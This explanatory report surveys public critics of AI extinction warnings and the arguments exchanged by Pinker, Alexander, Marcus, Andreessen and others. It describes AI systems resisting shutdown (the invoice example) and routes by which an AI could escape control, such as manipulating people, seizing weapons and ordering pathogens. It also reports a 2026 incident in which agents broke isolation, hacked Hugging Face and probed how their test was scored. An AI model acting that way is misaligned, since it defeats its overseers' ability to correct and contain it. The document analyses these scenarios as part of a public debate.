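# Public critics of AI extinction warnings, and the debate on YouTube, podcasts and social media

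## What is disputed and who takes part

The dispute over artificial intelligence (AI) and human extinction concerns the prediction that future AI systems could kill everyone or leave people permanently unable to decide their own future. Writers on the subject use *existential risk* for both outcomes and *extinction risk* for the first alone. The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the idea to general readers in 2014 with his book *Superintelligence*. Public argument grew in 2023, a few months after the company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT, and drew in many people who neither build nor study AI, including investors, podcasters, comedians, journalists and professors of other subjects. In September 2026, a researcher resigned from the AI company Anthropic with a public warning. According to the Axios article *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), millions of people then learned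 that AI researchers routinely estimate the probability of human extinction.

### The basic argument

At its simplest, the argument is that companies build AI systems that are more capable than people and pursue different goals, and that nobody has a reliable way to correct them, so the systems achieve their goals at the expense of ours. The extreme case is *superintelligence*, a hypothetical AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all mental tasks.

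The argument that AI could cause human extinction doesn't assume that AI would be malicious. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, gives two reasons to expect a mismatch between an AI system's goals and human goals. Designers may fail to specify correctly what they want the system to aim at. Whatever its final aim, the system is also likely to adopt intermediate aims, such as staying switched on and gaining money or computing power, because these help with almost any task. The journalist Jesse Singal, in *Will AI Kill You?*, retells the standard example of a "paperclip maximizer" that turns the whole universe, including people, into paperclips without bearing them any ill will.

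The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit that has warned about superintelligence for longer than almost anyone. In *The problem* (2025), its staff argue that although nobody can predict what a superintelligence would do, bad outcomes are more likely than good ones because most of the goals it might have would be very bad for people. This inference depends on where an AI's goals come from. It holds if training resembles a random draw from all possible goals, but it is much weaker if training on human writing and human feedback pulls a system toward human goals.

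A machine that predicts people better than they predict it can anticipate their attempts to correct it. The campaign group PauseAI, in *The extinction risk of superintelligent AI*, lists means such a machine might use: sending messages and payments to get people to do its work, taking over internet-connected vehicles or weapons, ordering a new pathogen from a laboratory, or convincing one country that another is about to launch a nuclear attack. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from effective malign agents* describes a slower route, in which AI systems may gather power and resources over time because they are better at gathering them. Its conclusion applies only if humanity builds superhuman systems, and it describes what happens by default.

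Some people who make the case skip steps. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study that breaks opinions about AI risk into chains of reasoning, attributes the version that includes mismatched goals to 12 speakers. Four speakers went straight from superior intelligence to loss of control. Their shorter version is weaker because it doesn't explain why the system would act against anybody.

Supporters of the warnings differ widely on how likely extinction is. MIRI's research leaders put the probability above 90 percent if governments do not intervene aggressively and soon. People in the field use the term *p(doom)* for a person's stated probability that AI will cause extinction or a comparable catastrophe.

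### The Statement on AI Risk

The best-known public form of the claim is the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, published on 30 May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, an American research and advocacy nonprofit. Signatories agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside the risks of pandemics and nuclear war. The statement contains no probability, date, mechanism or policy. The Center wanted it short so that people who found the subject awkward could speak up and see how many others shared their concern.

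Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who have both won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, signed the AI extinction statement. So did Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, the heads of three leading AI companies. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard textbook on AI, also signed, as did professors from Chinese universities and specialists in pandemics, climate and nuclear weapons. Leaders from Meta had not signed, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). In the same release, the Center's director, Dan Hendrycks, said governments also had to face the immediate risks of misinformation and malicious use.

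The signatures are good evidence that some of the most eminent people in the field, and the executives with the most to lose from regulation, were willing to rank AI with nuclear war. They don't reliably show how likely any signatory thought extinction was, or what share of AI researchers agreed, because the Center collected names and did not sample the profession. Surveys of researchers are better evidence of that share. On the day the warning was published, the Los Angeles Times asked in *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) whether it was a marketing ploy.

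### Four questions

That headline changed the subject. The Statement is about what AI might do, and the newspaper asked why people had signed it. Commentators often run together four questions:

- **Ability:** what can AI systems do now?
- **Speed:** how fast are they improving?
- **Control:** could a system escape correction by the people who run it, with catastrophic results?
- **Motive:** why do people issue the warnings, or wave them away?

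Whether AI can escape control, whether the people warning about it are sincere, and whether they gain from it, for example through a book deal, are separate questions, and an answer to one settles little about the others. The technology newsletter Big Technology, in a list of claims about the warnings of 2026, calls the percentages given for extinction guesswork but accepts that many people in Silicon Valley sincerely fear it. It rejects the idea that the warnings are marketing for the companies, because calls for a pause threaten revenue and planned stock market listings, but grants that speaking out can be good for a whistleblower's career.

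Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, answers the four questions in a way that suits neither side. In *AI risk ≠ AGI risk*, from March 2023, he doubted that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, had much to do with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks. He also did not expect AI to begin rapid self-improvement soon. He was still worried, and had signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause, because he thought harm depends more on access than on intelligence. A fool with the nuclear codes could destroy the world, he argued, and companies were connecting unreliable software to all kinds of systems. That June he told an interviewer that he was "not personally that concerned about extinction risk, at least for now" (Taipei Times, 2023).

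Marcus has kept to this position. At a conference in December 2025, he said that nobody can really align language models, meaning make them reliably follow human intentions (Axios, *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI*, 2025). In September 2026 he rejected the idea of extinction by 2030. By October he was predicting loss of life and calling self-regulation inadequate (Moriarty, *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*, 2026). He sides with the doubters on how capable AI is and how fast it is advancing, but his view on whether it can be controlled is close to that of the people he criticises.

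Most arguments against the warnings concern only part of the list. The *capability argument*, that AI is too limited or improves too slowly to threaten humanity, concerns ability and speed. The *self-interest argument*, that people warn of extinction because the warnings benefit them or their companies, concerns motive. The *common-origin argument*, that insiders agree because they share a community and its beliefs, regardless of the evidence, also concerns motive. Critics usually mean the community of *rationalists*, who are devoted to better reasoning, and *effective altruists*, an overlapping group who try to base their giving on evidence. Critics also make a *distraction argument*, that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI does now. This argument is about priorities, but its strength depends on whether people can control AI, since a one-in-ten chance of extinction would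 deserve a great deal of attention.

### Who takes part

In this report, an *AI skeptic* is someone who publicly doubts claims about AI's abilities, its danger or both. A skeptic's occupation is only a rough guide to which claims they doubt.

Public intellectuals, mostly professors and authors with a general readership, tend to doubt AI's abilities. They include Marcus and Cal Newport, a computer science professor at Georgetown University who also hosts a podcast. Newport dismisses superintelligence, but in *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm* he argues for intervention against the leading laboratories, because he thinks their belief in superintelligence makes them incapable of reform.

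Investors usually take the opposite view of AI's ability. Marc Andreessen, who co-founded the venture capital firm a16z, expects AI to bring something close to utopia and regards the fear of it as a moral panic, like earlier panics over electric lighting and the radio. He has a financial stake in the outcome, as do some officials. David Sacks, for example, was a venture investor before he became a White House adviser on AI in 2025.

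Critics of the technology industry distrust both investors and safety campaigners. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Ed Zitron, a public relations specialist with a podcast about technology companies, think the industry exaggerates what its products can do. Other critics leave the question of extinction open. *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn't Exist*, published in the left-wing magazine Current Affairs, asks why private companies hold so much power over the future, whether or not extinction happens.

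Comedians and science communicators disagree among themselves about the warnings. The comedian Andrew Doyle cites Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance of extinction within thirty years, and cautions readers against their instinct to group it with failed climate prophecies. The science writer Philip Ball, in Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, treats the extinction story as a myth that flatters the industry, and lists job losses and disinformation among the real dangers.

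*Safety advocates* are campaigners who believe that advanced AI could escape human control, with catastrophic results. Their opponents call them "doomers", and some advocates use the word for themselves. Several are also *creators*, people who make videos, podcasts or posts for an online audience, usually for income. Liron Shapira, for example, runs Doom Debates, a show whose stated mission is to raise awareness of "imminent extinction from AGI" and to improve the quality of debate. He invites opponents on, as in the episode *Gary Marcus vs. Liron Shapira*.

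### Why two camps are not enough

Press accounts often reduce the debate to two sides, one worried about present harms and the other about extinction. This picture grew out of a real dispute over the open letter that Marcus signed, which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published in March 2023. The letter asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and it gathered over 30,000 signatures. Some of its sharpest critics were researchers who already worked on the social harms of AI and thought the letter gave speculative dangers too much weight.

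*Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) describes the stereotypes that grew out of this quarrel. "Ethics" people supposedly care about bias and inequality, see the causes as social and reject the hype, while "alignment" people supposedly care about extinction, see the problem as technical and believe the hype. According to the paper, one underlying difference is real. People near the alignment end expect that continued progress will eventually produce systems nobody can control, while people near the other end consider this negligible or impossible in the foreseeable future. But both groups distrust AI companies' commitment to responsibility and support many of the same regulations.

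The rest of the debate fits less neatly into two camps. Bristow and colleagues list further disputes on which people combine views freely, such as whether AI will soon do most economically useful work and whether freely downloadable models are dangerous. They also name groups that belong to neither camp, including open-source developers, security professionals, libertarians and the "e/acc" movement, which wants faster development. Andreessen and Bender both reject the extinction claim but would agree on little else. Specialists also disagree about which beliefs are mistaken. When asked for the top misconception about catastrophic risk, one respondent in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) named the belief that AI will eventually destroy humans, and another named the belief that catastrophe is impossible.

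Bristow and colleagues also argue that talk of extinction can help companies gain publicity, recruit staff, attract investment and shape regulation. Some critics would like safety researchers to admit this whether or not the danger is real. The paper relies on argument and examples. It gives no count of how many people hold each combination of views, and they knew of no comprehensive map of these views.

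### What counts as expertise

The term "non-expert" is hard to apply. Newport is a computer scientist, but his academic research was on the theory of distributed systems, not machine learning. Bender has never run an AI laboratory, though she studies language, which language models process. Zitron has no significant technical credentials, but much of his writing is about corporate finance and publicity. The Center for AI Safety sorted its own signatories into "AI Scientists" and "Other Notable Figures". It listed Amodei as a scientist, and put Altman, who runs OpenAI, and the climate writer Bill McKibben among the notable figures.

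The same problem arose when Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned in September 2026. In The Daily Wire's *Only a few people win from AI hysteria*, a conservative commentator called him a "random guy" whom television had presented as an expert. It makes more sense to ask what a person is expert in and which of the four questions that expertise helps answer.

The people who build and test AI systems know most about what those systems can do, and linguists and cognitive scientists help judge whether a good answer reflects understanding. Company researchers have an advantage in judging how fast AI is improving because they see models before release, but their careers and the value of their shares depend on the answer.

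Control is harder because it contains two problems. The first is whether a system would resist correction, which is a matter for machine learning and computer security. The second is whether it could then kill everyone, which depends on epidemiology, weapons and the conduct of war. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* objects that most of the worried insiders know very little about such fields. Michael Vermeer, who studies the security risks of new technologies at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, makes a related complaint in the Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026). He regards extinction forecasts as "prophecies" because each relies on assumptions nobody can test. He and his colleagues examined nuclear weapons, pathogens and deliberate changes to the climate as routes to extinction, and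 found that anyone attempting it would face serious obstacles but that the threat "cannot be ruled out". The newspaper's columnist wrote that AI is not about to wipe out humankind, which is a stronger claim than the RAND finding supports.

Safety advocates reply to Vermeer that specialists can judge the routes to extinction they know, but a system more capable than they are might find another. If that is right, knowledge of pathogens or missiles can lower the estimated risk from each known route but can never bring the total to zero. The possibility of an unknown route also makes the claim very difficult to test, which was Vermeer's point.

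Knowing about neural networks is little help in judging motive. Historians, sociologists and reporters who follow money are better placed, and a publicist like Zitron may recognise a sales pitch sooner than an engineer would. In the Prospect article, Bender complains that reporters treat industry insiders as credible experts, whether enthusiastic or terrified, and either ignore critics or confine them to the role of sceptic. She wants many kinds of expertise to counter the companies' power. Her case is strong on the social effects of AI and the companies' conduct. It is weaker on whether a future system would resist correction, because much of the relevant evidence comes from experiments on the models themselves, and the companies hold the newest ones.

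## 2014 to 2022: public intellectuals answer the first warnings

No laboratory had anything close to a superintelligent machine to test in 2014, so Nick Bostrom, who then ran the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, reasoned from first principles in *Superintelligence*. He argued that an AI that passed human ability might keep improving itself in a runaway loop, and could destroy us simply because nobody had built concern for human welfare into its aims. The writer Mark O'Connell, who spent some months listening to Bostrom's circle at about this time, later recalled in The Irish Times a small, vocal group whose subject most people knew only from science fiction. He was fascinated by the group's ideas but did not believe them, and he remains unconvinced.

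Elon Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking took the idea to a much larger audience. Musk recommended Bostrom's book on Twitter in August 2014 and called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. That December, Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence could end the human race. Neither was an AI researcher. Hawking studied black holes and the early universe, and Musk ran companies that made cars and rockets, though he helped found OpenAI in 2015. Philip Ball complains in Prospect that people received Hawking's prophecies with "guru-like gravitas". He has a point about reporters who treated fame as expertise, but Hawking's lack of AI credentials doesn't refute Bostrom's argument.

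Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz studied New York Times articles about AI from January 1986 to May 2016. According to *Tweeting AI* (Manikonda and Kambhampati, 2017), they found that coverage rose sharply from 2009 and was more optimistic than pessimistic throughout the period, though fears of losing control of AI grew in its last few years.

### What Twitter users said about AI in 2017

Lydia Manikonda and Subbarao Kambhampati, computer scientists at Arizona State University, wanted to know whether specialists and the general public talked about AI differently. They collected 2.3 million tweets with hashtags such as #ai and #machinelearning. After removing duplicates, they had about 200,000 tweets by 33,000 users, all from February 2017. These users represented the general public in the study.

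Finding experts to compare them with was harder, and the researchers did it twice. The earlier version of the work, *Tweeting AI* (Manikonda, Dudley and Kambhampati, 2017), used a list of 30 "AI Influencers" from a team at IBM. The list included Gary Marcus and several working researchers, but also Musk. For the later version, the researchers started with 100 known experts, looked through the accounts those experts followed, and kept people whose biographies used AI terms. This gave them 9,851 experts, about half of whom they couldn't classify as students, academics or people in industry.

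Both versions measured emotion with a program that counts positive and negative words. Both report that the two groups were positive about AI overall and that the experts were more negative. The second claim is misleading. In the later paper, the experts scored higher than the general group for negative words (0.60 against 0.248), but also far higher for positive words (3.25 against 0.82). The experts used more than five positive words for each negative one, compared with a little over three in the general group, so their language was more positive on balance.

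The result depended heavily on which experts were chosen. With IBM's list, 35 percent of the experts' tweets got at least one retweet, compared with 63 percent for the general group, and Manikonda and colleagues concluded that ordinary users spread information faster. With the larger sample, the experts were slightly ahead, at 72 percent compared with 69, which reversed the conclusion.

The two groups differed most clearly in subject matter. The largest topic in the general group's tweets about AI was how automation would affect the future (37 percent), while the experts' largest topic was how to build AI systems (25 percent). This isn't quite a comparison of laypeople with specialists, because the most common occupations in the general group included manager, entrepreneur, consultant and software developer. Neither paper included a question about extinction, and counting words couldn't have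 shown whether people believed it was a risk.

### Pinker's case before ChatGPT

Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist known for his books on language and the decline of violence, has argued against the extinction warnings for more than ten years. He made an early version of his argument in Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), a collection of short answers by scientists and writers. He wrote that engineers build safeguards into food processors, table saws and cars, and would do the same for AI without needing any new moral philosophy. In his view, people who feared that a system would disregard human safety in pursuit of some other goal were assuming that AI would arrive faster than anyone could design precautions. He called progress "hype-defyingly slow" and said people would have plenty of time to learn from each small step.

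This is a good description of how most machines became safe, but it assumes that AI advances slowly and that the companies building it are careful. Pinker undercut both assumptions in his open letter of September 2026. He admitted that he had underestimated how capable language models would become and hadn't foreseen how recklessly companies would release them, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家, in *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*. He also noted the irony that many of the people driving the race came from the community that had warned about it.

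In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), Pinker argued at greater length that people who feared AI confused intelligence with motivation and imagined intelligence as a potion that could solve any problem. He considered the paperclip story self-refuting because it requires engineers brilliant enough to build an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to give it control of the world without testing it, and a machine that can rearrange matter but can't work out what its owners meant.

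The objection about the engineers is serious, though the events of 2026 have made careless release easier to imagine. The objection about the machine is hard to reconcile with Pinker's own view of motivation. If intelligence doesn't make a system want anything in particular, it doesn't make the system want to do what people meant. A machine could understand its owners perfectly and still pursue whatever its training had rewarded. Bostrom also separates intelligence from goals, and bases his warning on that distinction.

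Émile P. Torres, a writer on existential risk who then published as Phil Torres, made a cruder attack on the book in Salon, telling readers not to trust Pinker's scholarship and urging them to search his citations for errors, perhaps "intentionally concealed" ones. The blog Why Evolution Is True published Pinker's reply in *A response from Steve Pinker to Salon's hit piece on Enlightenment Now* (2019).

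### A challenge and two open letters

By 2026 Pinker's best-known opponent was Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten. Alexander also co-wrote *AI 2027*, an April 2025 forecast with an ending in which a superintelligent AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. On 20 September 2026, soon after a resignation at Anthropic put extinction in the news, he challenged Pinker on X to a public debate, with an audience vote and money at stake.

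Pinker refused, writing that formal debates are "a spectator sport, not an epistemic tool" (Pinker (2026), in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*). He said they squeeze a complicated issue into two sides and reward put-downs, and that the result depends on who buys tickets. He liked the idea of betting, but thought bets should be about predictions anyone can verify and that a change in an audience's opinion doesn't qualify. Alexander replied with his own open letter. He agreed that debates are bad for finding the truth, but said he had proposed one because he thought Pinker's public writing on AI was dishonourable and wanted to read it back to him on stage. Podcasters and debating societies had meanwhile sent him many offers to host.

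The written exchange was better than the debate would probably have been, because each man had to state an argument the other could quote.

### Is intelligence a single quantity?

Pinker's letter lists four arguments. In the first, he describes an intelligent system as a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others. He says extinction scenarios instead treat intelligence as a "quantity of power" that increases in a straight line from animals to dull people, clever people, AI, and finally a machine that knows everything.

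He had argued this with Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, in the summer of 2022. They debated whether larger versions of GPT-3, the OpenAI language model that preceded ChatGPT, would eventually do all the intellectual work that people do. Pinker thought the question was badly framed because he found "general intelligence" meaningless as a goal for engineers. When the two men returned to the subject in July, New Savanna's *Steven Pinker and Scott Aaronson debate the nature of intelligence and superintelligence* (2022) offered a sympathetic explanation of Pinker's attitude. He had spent years studying the detailed mental machinery people use to form regular and irregular verbs, and someone with that background wants to know how a thing works before accepting that there can be more of it.

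Alexander replies that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in any ordinary use of the word, that later models will be more intelligent still, and that at some point they will pass us. He says his argument needs only this common-sense view, but he also offers evidence that intelligence behaves like a quantity. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the common factor *g*. Researchers have found something similar in rats and primates. In AI, he cites work by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto in which a single factor accounts for about 80 percent of the variation in models' scores on tests ranging from grammar to software engineering.

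He also retells a 2017 joke paper's mock proof that no machine could ever be larger than a person. The supposed reasoning is that some people are tall and thin and others short and fat, so size isn't a single quantity, and it makes no sense to call a machine bigger than a human, even though a cruise ship is.

Pinker had answered part of this four years earlier, in the 2022 exchange. He accepted *g* as a measurement and compared it to horsepower, which is a real property of a car but doesn't explain how the car moves. That is a fair point about explanation, but horsepower is a decent guide to which car will win a race, and a warning about AI needs only that kind of guide. Alexander has the stronger argument on the narrow question of whether it makes sense to call one system more intelligent than another and to expect its successors to be more intelligent still.

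One could strengthen Pinker's objection by accepting that intelligence is a measurable quantity and questioning how much advantage more of it gives. Richard Hanania, a political writer who published an email exchange with Pinker, had argued that returns to intelligence diminish (Hanania, in *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence as a "Magical Potion"*). If so, a machine could beat every human on every test and still have only a modest advantage against eight billion people who already control the power stations. The common factor in test scores can't settle this, because the tests don't measure the ability to overpower people.

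Alexander accepts that AI is now better than people at many things and worse at others, but he expects continued improvement to raise even its weakest abilities above human level. He agrees that progress will eventually level off, and sees no good reason to expect this to happen just below human ability. But there is also no good reason to expect it at any particular point above human ability, and how dangerous AI becomes depends on where that point is.

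### Can a machine think its way to new knowledge?

The second half of Pinker's first argument is that any system, however clever, is limited by what it knows about the world, which it can learn only through observation and experiment. A drug company can't discover the effects of taking a pill for five years just by reasoning about them. This counts against stories in which a new AI invents entirely new weapons within days.

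How much waiting for experiments slows an AI depends on the subject. Mathematics doesn't require laboratory experiments, and Alexander points to OpenAI's claim that one of its unreleased models has solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. In software, running code to see whether it works may take a fraction of a second. Medicine and engineering are much slower, though an AI could speed them up by choosing better experiments or running many at once.

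The argument is also weaker against dangers that need little new knowledge. IT之家 reports that the risks Pinker takes seriously are bioterrorism, cyberattacks and AI agents that operate without enough restraint. A terrorist who wants help with a known pathogen needs information that others have already discovered by experiment. So Pinker's argument is a reason to doubt that an AI could quickly invent an unstoppable weapon, but it is less reassuring about weapons that already exist.

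### Would a clever machine want to dominate?

The argument most closely associated with Pinker is that intelligence doesn't bring a desire for power. The editor's introduction to Pinker in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* quotes him as saying that tales of AI catastrophe "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". Human tyrants exist because natural selection shaped the brains of a primate species in which males competed for rank, and language models didn't evolve that way. In his open letter, Pinker also says the paperclip story mistakes intelligence for a drive to dominate.

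This is persuasive as a claim about desire, but the usual warning relies instead on *instrumental convergence*, Bostrom's name for the way different goals lead to the same intermediate aims. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro had set out an early version of the idea in 2008.

Suppose an office uses an AI system to process invoices, and the system ranks its possible plans only by how many invoices it will have finished by five o'clock. It starts at nine and processes ten an hour. Its operator plans to switch it off at noon, which would leave the total at 30. If it can stop the operator, the total will be 80. A system that picks the plan with the highest total will therefore stop the operator, without any fear of death or love of power. The ranking of the plans would be the same if the task were translating documents or solving chess puzzles. Extra computers would also raise the total in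 each case, so the system has a reason to acquire them.

In 2015 Pinker asked why an AI system would ever want to disable its safeguards. One possible reason, as in the invoice example, is that a safeguard may keep the system from getting a higher score.

But Pinker can answer with the same example. If the system also incurs a penalty of 100 for interfering with its operator, stopping the switch-off is worth minus 20 and accepting it is still worth 30, so the system lets itself be switched off. Pinker has long held that weighing several goals against one another is part of intelligence, so he expects competent engineers to build systems that do it. The remaining question is whether they can. Developers train language models on examples and feedback rather than writing penalties into a table, then test whether the models behave as they hoped. A model may therefore have learned something slightly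 different from what its developers intended.

A case from July 2026 gives some evidence. A large group of OpenAI's agents, which the company had meant to keep isolated from one another, found ways to communicate and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Singal recounts in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony* that OpenAI didn't notice until Hugging Face told it. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, investigated and concluded in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration in the OpenAI / Hugging Face incident* (2026) that the agents' main motive seemed to be to find out how their test was scored. This looks like instrumental convergence on a small scale, since the agents broke in because it might help them with something else. It is weaker evidence about resistance to shutdown, because the agents were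 taking a test of hacking ability and breaking into computers was close to what OpenAI had asked them to do.

The idea has since become a common reply to Pinker on YouTube. When Liron Shapira of Doom Debates reviewed the week's news with the author Robert Wright that autumn, one segment was titled "Pinker vs. Instrumental Convergence" (Shapira, in *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright*).

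### Pinker's record on AI progress

Alexander also accuses Pinker of being repeatedly wrong about how fast AI would improve, starting with a prediction in 2019, around the time of GPT-2. A 2022 prediction was about a sum that Marcus had found the models of the day couldn't do, which was to say how many trophies are on a table if you put down two and then add another. Alexander expected larger models to get it right. He says Pinker guessed that they wouldn't, and that GPT-4 then did it easily. In 2023, he says, Pinker noted that chatbots couldn't work out that someone who was alive in the morning and the evening must have been alive in the afternoon, and wrote of the technology, "I doubt it will improve exponentially".

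Pinker called AI progress slow in his 2015 contribution to Edge. *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* (Aaronson, 2022) lists Pinker, Marcus and two others as more impressed by GPT-3's blunders, and Aaronson and Alexander as more impressed by what it could do. In 2026 Pinker admitted that he had underestimated language models, which settles the question of their abilities.

Alexander overstates the charge a little, though. He says Pinker seems to have thought at every stage that AI was unlikely to get more intelligent than it already was. Pinker didn't say that in his 2023 remark. Someone can doubt exponential improvement and still expect a lot of improvement, and "exponential" means very little unless someone specifies what is supposed to grow. Pinker's poor forecasts of AI's abilities are also a reason to distrust his next one, but not his views on control.

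Pinker has tried to apply the same test to his critic. His follow-up essay of November 2026 (Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*) opens with the mass killing in *AI 2027*, and notes that 2027, then about six weeks away, was the authors' single most likely year when they published. That was their most likely year for the arrival of AI as capable as people, and Pinker confuses it with the date of the killing, which the passage he quotes puts in mid-2030. He does mention that the authors' median estimates were somewhat later than 2027. Still, it will soon be possible to check their forecast about ability, and Pinker said people should bet on predictions of that kind.

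### Odds, motives and remedies

Pinker cites statements by Alexander that put the chance of AI wiping out humanity at between one in five and one in three. Pinker's main objection to such estimates dates from at least 2023, when the economist Tyler Cowen quoted it with approval in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk*. Pinker described people who start from a couple of assumptions and reason abstractly from there, "throwing in one dubious assumption after another".

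Long chains of reasoning deserve suspicion because each uncertain step lowers the chance that the whole argument is true. If an argument needs five things to be true, and each has an 80 percent chance given the ones before it, the whole argument has a chance of about 33 percent. But that is Alexander's higher figure, so to argue that the danger is negligible, Pinker would have to show that some of the steps are very unlikely or that there are many more of them. Alexander would also have difficulty defending the higher figure, because nobody can measure the probability of any step and small changes compound. At 50 percent each, the same five steps give about 3 percent.

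Alexander had also accused Pinker of making or spreading personal attacks on people who worry about AI, including claims that they are afraid because they are male and that their unconventional lives make them untrustworthy. Pinker denied it, apologised for any offence he had caused by accident, and said that he attacks ideas, not people. In the 2023 passage, however, he wrote that the people worried about AI shared a bad habit of thought, "not to mention membership", with parts of the rationalist and effective altruist communities. This is milder than what Alexander alleged, but it is still a remark about who holds the belief, and an early form of the common-origin argument.

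A few days after the November essay, Pinker continued his argument on the podcast of Michael Shermer, a writer known for debunking pseudoscience. The episode covered whether intelligence brings a desire for power and where estimates of the odds of extinction come from (Shermer (2026), in *AI Doomsday Predictions Don’t Add Up*).

Pinker and Alexander partly agree on what to do. Pinker wants careful safety engineering, with independent oversight, accountability and human control, and thinks predictions of doom don't help achieve it. Alexander also wants better safety research, but he would add an international agreement to slow AI down. The case for accepting the drawbacks of a slowdown depends heavily on whether the chance of extinction is anywhere near one in five.

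## 2023 to spring 2026: the argument that the warnings serve those who give them

Pinker and Alexander argued mainly about whether the warnings are true. In the spring of 2023, many people began to ask what those who gave the warnings stood to gain, largely because of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, which was selling its models throughout this period. In mid-May, Altman told a Senate panel that government intervention would be "critical" to reduce the risks of increasingly powerful models. Within days he told reporters in London that OpenAI might "cease operating" in the European Union if the EU's new AI rules were too strict, and after a backlash he wrote that the company had no plans to leave. On 30 May he signed the statement that ranks AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

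Two groups that agree on little else decided that AI extinction warnings were self-serving. Critics of the industry thought the warnings advertised its products and led to weak regulation. Investors, and later a White House adviser, thought the warnings would lead to strict regulation that protected big companies from small ones.

### Fear as advertising

Wong (2023) interviewed several of the industry's critics for his Atlantic article *Human Extinction Makes for Brilliant PR*. Emily Bender told him that talk of extinction "makes the product seem more powerful". Wong added that investors would be drawn to a company whose technology might rank with nuclear fission. He also thought the warnings could help a company defend itself, because it could point to its public calls for regulation when someone blamed it for harm. Mark Zuckerberg told Congress in 2018 that he would welcome "the right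 regulation", and in Wong's view Meta then failed miserably to limit misinformation.

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies how the press covers technology, had already made the advertising argument in April, in Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook*. She adapted it from the journalist Joseph Bernstein, who had argued that people who said political advertisements on Facebook had swung elections were unintentionally telling advertisers that the advertisements worked. She argued that warnings about superintelligence similarly suggest to investors and job applicants that OpenAI may be able to build it. She was harder on people with no AI product to sell, such as Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, and Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology. She wrote that panic was their product and their source of income.

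The critics also objected to the regulation being proposed. Altman had asked for a new government agency, and Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging app Signal, described his request to Wong as "regulatory sabotage". She expected the companies to help design the agency and then hollow it out. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, argued from the history of technology that the greatest risks come from the people who control it. If so, any remedy that leaves those people in charge warrants caution.

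The critics' version can be set out as follows:

1. Anyone who says that a product might end humanity implies that it is, or soon will be, extraordinarily powerful.
2. Powerful products attract investors, customers and recruits, and lawmakers who fear a future machine tend to ask its makers how to regulate it.
3. So the heads of AI companies gain from warning of extinction, both in sales and in weak rules.
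4. People who gain from a claim may make it whether or not it is true.
5. So the public should give these warnings little weight.

Several of Wong's sources also thought that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, but the argument doesn't depend on that.

### Fear as a barrier to competitors

Marc Andreessen (2023) published the investors' version of this argument, *Why AI Will Save the World*, on 6 June. He borrowed a distinction that economists draw from the American ban on alcohol in the 1920s. "Baptists" supported the ban because they sincerely believed alcohol was ruining society, while "Bootleggers" supported it because they profited from selling alcohol illegally. In his account, the Baptists of AI sincerely believe in the danger, and the Bootleggers are company heads who would make more money if regulation shielded them from start-ups and open-source developers.

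He expects the Bootleggers to win. He cites as precedent the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. Congress passed it to deal with banks that were "too big to fail", and the same banks then grew much larger. R Street Institute's *The political economy of artificial intelligence* describes how this could happen with AI. Lawmakers who lack expertise turn to the companies they want to regulate, and the companies end up writing the rules.

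Andreessen then widened the charge to people who earn a salary or receive grants for work on the danger, who he said "are paid to be doomers". He wrote that people who build AI and say they fear it are confessing guilt so that they can claim credit for an important invention, and that others had joined a cult.

His argument about regulation has the same structure as the critics':

1. Strict rules are easier for established companies to afford than for start-ups or open-source developers.
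2. Warnings of extinction make strict rules more likely.
3. So established companies gain from the warnings, as do people whose income depends on donors who fear extinction.
4. People who gain from a claim may make it whether or not it is true.
5. So lawmakers should not write rules on the strength of these warnings.

The critics' version predicts that big AI companies will ask for weak rules, and Andreessen's predicts that they will ask for strict ones. Both could be right about a licence that a large company can easily get and a start-up can't afford, but not about a rule that would seriously constrain the large companies too.

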